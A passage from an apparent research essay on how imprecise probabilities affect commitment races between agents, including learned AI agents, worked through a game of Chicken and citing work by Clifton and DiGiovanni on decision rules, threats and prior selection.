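Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. Suppose Alice had a third option, a lottery that picks one of her two policies at even odds before the driver studies her but lowers her payoff by 0.1. The lottery is worth −0.7 at 2%, which beats yielding, and −2.1 at 30%, which beats daring. No single act beats it throughout the range, so maximality allows it. But it is not the best act at any probability, so E-admissibility rules it out. That seems the better verdict, because tossing a coin would give her the same odds without the 0.1 loss.

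Gamma-maximin gives an answer even if the range runs from 0% to 100%. In Alice's game it uses only the top of her range, 30%, so she acts as if that were her prior. If the top were 9% she would dare, and if it were 11% she would yield. But the edges of such a range are usually vague. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* takes this vagueness as a sign that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones. An agent that replaces a single prior with a range therefore still has to choose an exact number for the edge of the range.

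Liu (2013), in *Rationalizability under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, extends two of these rules to games. Each player has a set of probabilities for what the others will do and assumes that they use the same rule she does. In Chicken this excludes neither act, because daring is best against someone who yields and yielding is best against someone who dares. Alice therefore can't predict what the driver will do just from knowing that he uses the same rule.

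### Trouble with choices over time

These rules can give poor results when choices come one after another. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the bets an agent must accept under maximality, E-admissibility or gamma-maximin never add up to a certain loss. But their proof doesn't cover bets the agent turns down.

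Suppose somebody offers Alice a bet that wins her $9 if the driver is unyielding and loses her $1 if he isn't. Across her range, the bet's expected value runs from −$0.80 to $2. After she answers, she unexpectedly gets a second offer, which loses her $8 if the driver is unyielding and wins her $2 if he isn't. Its expected value runs from −$1 to $1.80. Accepting both bets would earn her $1 whether or not the driver is unyielding. Gamma-maximin tells her to refuse each bet, and the two permissive rules allow her to refuse each.

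Gamma-maximin can also make Alice abandon a plan for no good reason. Suppose here that a crash has a payoff of −5, so she should dare if the chance of an unyielding driver is below 20%. The driver is equally likely to come from either of two towns. She knows that the towns' percentages of unyielding drivers add up to 32, but either percentage could be anywhere from 2% to 30%.

Before she learns which town he comes from, her overall chance of meeting an unyielding driver is exactly 16%. A plan to dare in both cases is therefore worth −0.8, which beats −1 for yielding. Once she learns the town, the chance is again somewhere between 2% and 30%. Daring could now be worth as little as −1.5, so she yields. She knows beforehand that she would yield whichever town it is, so at the planning stage she would give up as much as 0.2 in payoff to bind herself to the plan or to avoid learning the town.

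Schervish and colleagues call this kind of failure sequential incoherence. Seidenfeld's *A Contrast Between two Decision Rules* (2004) compares gamma-maximin with E-admissibility, and Troffaes cites him as arguing against gamma-maximin in sequential problems. The example is awkward for a commitment race because a cautious rule can give an agent a reason to commit early. An updateless Alice who applied gamma-maximin to whole policies would dare in both towns and keep to it.

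A natural remedy is to judge whole plans instead of single acts. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) describes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which lets an agent pick any plan that its imprecise beliefs allow. An agent that follows this rule is immune to sure losses. If Alice compares plans for both bets together, she can rule out refusing both, because accepting both is a dollar better at every probability. The agent can pick among the remaining plans using a further principle, such as gamma-maximin or respect for moral constraints.

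This makes imprecise beliefs a workable basis for updateless choice, but the range doesn't determine the policy. Clifton and DiGiovanni note that if an agent avoids such losses, an observer can describe its behaviour as if it had a definite prior. That prior might have nothing to do with what the agent consciously believes. If Alice picks the policy of daring, she looks like an agent that started below 10%. If she is also updateless, she will crash into an unyielding driver, as that agent would.

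### Reasons to expect a weaker race

One could argue that an agent like Alice has little reason to hurry. With a definite prior of 5%, daring is the best policy, and delay might lose her the chance to commit first. With a range from 2% to 30%, no early commitment is uniquely best. This argument is a reconstruction, although Clifton and DiGiovanni recommend suspending judgement where nothing settles a belief or a decision. As it stands, the argument is weak, because a rule that allows either act doesn't require her to wait, and she can still dare on a whim.

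The argument is stronger if waiting is one of her options. Suppose Alice can wait to find out which type of driver she faces, but half of the normal drivers use the delay to commit to daring. If she finds a normal driver who hasn't committed, she dares and loses nothing. Otherwise she yields and loses 1.

| Policy | At 2% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dare at once | −0.2 | −3 |
| Yield at once | −1 | −1 |
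| Wait, then decide | −0.51 | −0.65 |

Waiting is now better than yielding at every probability in the range, and gamma-maximin recommends it. The permissive rules still allow daring at once, which is the best policy when the probability is below about 5.3%. If every normal driver used the delay to commit, waiting would be no better than yielding, but gamma-maximin still would not recommend that Alice dare at once. A cautious rule therefore favours waiting in this game, and two cautious agents would not crash.

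But a cautious agent won't always yield. Suppose a reputation for yielding could reduce Alice's payoff in later encounters by anything from 0 to 4. Yielding might then be worth as little as −5, and under gamma-maximin she should dare. The two towns were another exception, though probably a rare one, because one town's percentage had to be low if the other's was high. If Alice is unsure how unyielding her rivals are in general, she is likely to err in the same direction in every encounter, so spreading her policy over many of them won't remove the risk.

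Third, the rival may not be able to read the commitment. A steering wheel flying out of a window is easy to see, but a policy inside a neural network may not be. Suppose a normal driver who fails to notice Alice's commitment expects her to yield, and therefore dares. If 2% of drivers are unyielding and 90% of normal drivers read her correctly, she loses 1.18 on average by committing. About 92% of normal drivers would have to read her correctly for committing to beat yielding. If 30% of drivers are unyielding, committing isn't worthwhile even if every normal driver reads her correctly.

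In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) responds to the claim that updateless agents don't need to make commitments. He points out that this assumes an agent can make its updatelessness credible to others, which he calls a big assumption. This is even harder for an agent with no definite prior, because a rival who inspected it would find no number from which to work out its policy.

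A rival might be able to predict the agent even if the agent has no definite prior. If the rival can run a copy of the agent, it can observe what the copy does when an opponent refuses to back down. This works well if the agent behaves consistently, but less well if its choice changes with the wording of the situation, because the rival then has to guess the wording too.

Unreadable commitments discourage a race only among agents who know that others can't read their commitments. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) shows what can happen when an agent is wrong about this. One agent threatens another, who doesn't know whether the threatener has really bound itself to carry out the threat. Suppose, for illustration, that the target loses 1 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so it gives in if it thinks there is more than a 10%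 chance that the threat is real. The threatener believes the target puts this chance at 20%, so it binds itself. But the target puts the chance at 5% and refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

Mistakes like this may be hard to avoid because several models of another agent can fit the same observations. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* gives the example of someone who mistakes a serious nuclear threat for a bluff. A bluffer and a committed agent may behave identically until someone refuses their demands.

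### Reasons to expect a stronger race

The arguments for a weaker race mostly assume that Alice knows her range and has a rule for acting on it. A learned agent may have neither. Its response when a rival dares could then depend on the mix of opponents in its training, the stage at which training ended, or how someone happened to describe the encounter.

Clifton (2020) comes close to this argument. He writes that an agent may have many reasonable priors, especially if its beliefs are a complicated property of a neural network. Beliefs about another agent's private information are particularly hard to learn from observation, so experience may not narrow them much. He concludes that agents built by different developers won't arrive at the same priors by default. DiGiovanni (2023) adds that capable agents may have adapted to different populations of opponents, and so may bargain differently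 even if they endorse the same decision theory.

Neither of them discusses what happens when both sides have only a range. To see how this could go wrong, suppose two agents share Alice's range and follow a permissive rule, and accidents of training make each equally likely to dare or yield. They crash in a quarter of their meetings, and each loses at least 2.75 on average. If both had yielded, neither would have lost more than 1. The true chance of meeting an agent committed to daring is 50%, well outside the range they both started with. The rule didn't require either agent to dare, and neither could have predicted from it what the other would do.

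The even split is invented and may be too pessimistic. If the accidents produce daring in fewer than one agent in ten, daring would in fact be the better choice, and crashes between two daring agents would happen in fewer than one meeting in a hundred. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He doesn't think aggressive demands will be the norm, because a wider range of agents accepts fair ones. But he thinks the space of possible minds is large, so nobody can be confident that every advanced system will find the risks of conflict greater than the gains from exploiting others.

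His main argument concerns two updateless agents whose priors may differ. The more each agent expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to dare. If each has only a range of probabilities for the other swerving, this reason has no definite strength, and whether they crash depends on whatever else determines their choices.

Unpredictability could deter some rivals. A cautious driver who can't tell whether Alice will dare may swerve, but a less cautious one may see that she could easily yield and decide to test her. So the effect of an agent's indefinite prior depends partly on how its rival handles uncertainty, which the agent doesn't know.

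### Choosing a prior for gain

Alice could also choose her prior deliberately. Her evidence allows any figure between 2% and 30%, so she might as well adopt the one that serves her best. If she adopts 2% and normal drivers can see that she has, they swerve, just as they would if she had thrown away the steering wheel. A rival would find it hard to call her choice irrational, since 2% is coherent and fits her evidence.

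Choosing a belief this way may seem odd, since people can't normally change their beliefs without new evidence. Clifton (2020) raises the same worry about agents who try to agree on a prior, and answers that there may be many reasonable priors. If so, an agent can choose a prior without deceiving itself only within its own range. An agent with a range from 2% to 9% gains nothing by choosing among those priors, because it dares whichever one it picks. An agent with Alice's range can choose between a prior that commits it to daring and one that doesn't.

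The rival can do the same. Suppose both have a range from 2% to 30%, and each publicly and irrevocably adopts one end of it before learning what the other has done:

| | Rival adopts 30% | Rival adopts 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice adopts 30% | Neither commits to daring, and each loses at most 1 | Alice loses 1 and the rival loses nothing |
| Alice adopts 2% | Alice loses nothing and the rival loses 1 | They crash, and each loses 10 |

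This is Chicken again, except that the players choose priors instead of moves. If q is the chance that the rival adopts the 2% prior, Alice's expected payoff from adopting it is −10q. If we count her loss in the top row as 1 throughout, she should adopt the 2% prior only if q is below 0.1.

She therefore needs a probability for q before she can choose her prior. If her belief about q is also a range, say from 5% to 40%, adopting 2% is worth between −0.5 and −4, and the rules give conflicting answers, as they did about daring. She could pick a value of q strategically, but whether that benefits her depends on whether the rival is doing the same with its own estimate. Each further step produces another table with the same payoffs and threshold. Choosing a decision rule strategically doesn't help either. Gamma-maximax would make her dare, but adopting it is wise only if the rival is unlikely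 to adopt it too.

This regress is a reconstruction. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) describe a similar one for people who trust a method because it has worked before. They need a reason to think that whatever made it work is still operating, and that reason can't rest entirely on the method's record. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that beliefs must eventually rest on principles that people accept for reasons other than success.

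Alice's regress also has to stop at some such principle. Their examples include indifference, which would have her yield, but also imprecision, which would return her to a range of priors. A learned agent probably wouldn't get as far as choosing a principle. It would adopt whichever prior looked advantageous given the beliefs training had left it with, so its strategic choice would still depend on an accident of training.

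Alice could also claim to have a prior of 2% while still believing in the range. This is less risky than adopting that prior, since she can yield if the bluff fails, but rivals who know she can yield will give her claim little weight. The target in Clifton's threat example also gains by understating how likely it thinks the threat is to be real, so he doubts that agents could agree on a prior by averaging their reported beliefs. Suppose the threatener reports 16% and the target's honest figure is 14%. If the target reports honestly, the average is 15% and it would give in. If it reports 2% instead, the average is 9% and it would refuse.

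Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on a measure of how well a belief fits the evidence both sides have seen. Their agents would then use the best-fitting probability in high-stakes encounters. This leaves less room for false reports, and in his example it prevents the disaster, because a threatener who knows what the target believes threatens only when the threat will work.

Fitting the prior to a shared record isn't enough in Chicken, where either side can commit. If the record contains ten earlier rivals and none of them refused to yield, the best-fitting probability that a rival will refuse is zero, so both agents dare and crash. The developers would also have to agree on who yields, which Clifton treats as a separate problem of choosing among equilibria. Each developer would still prefer an agreement under which the other's agent gives way.
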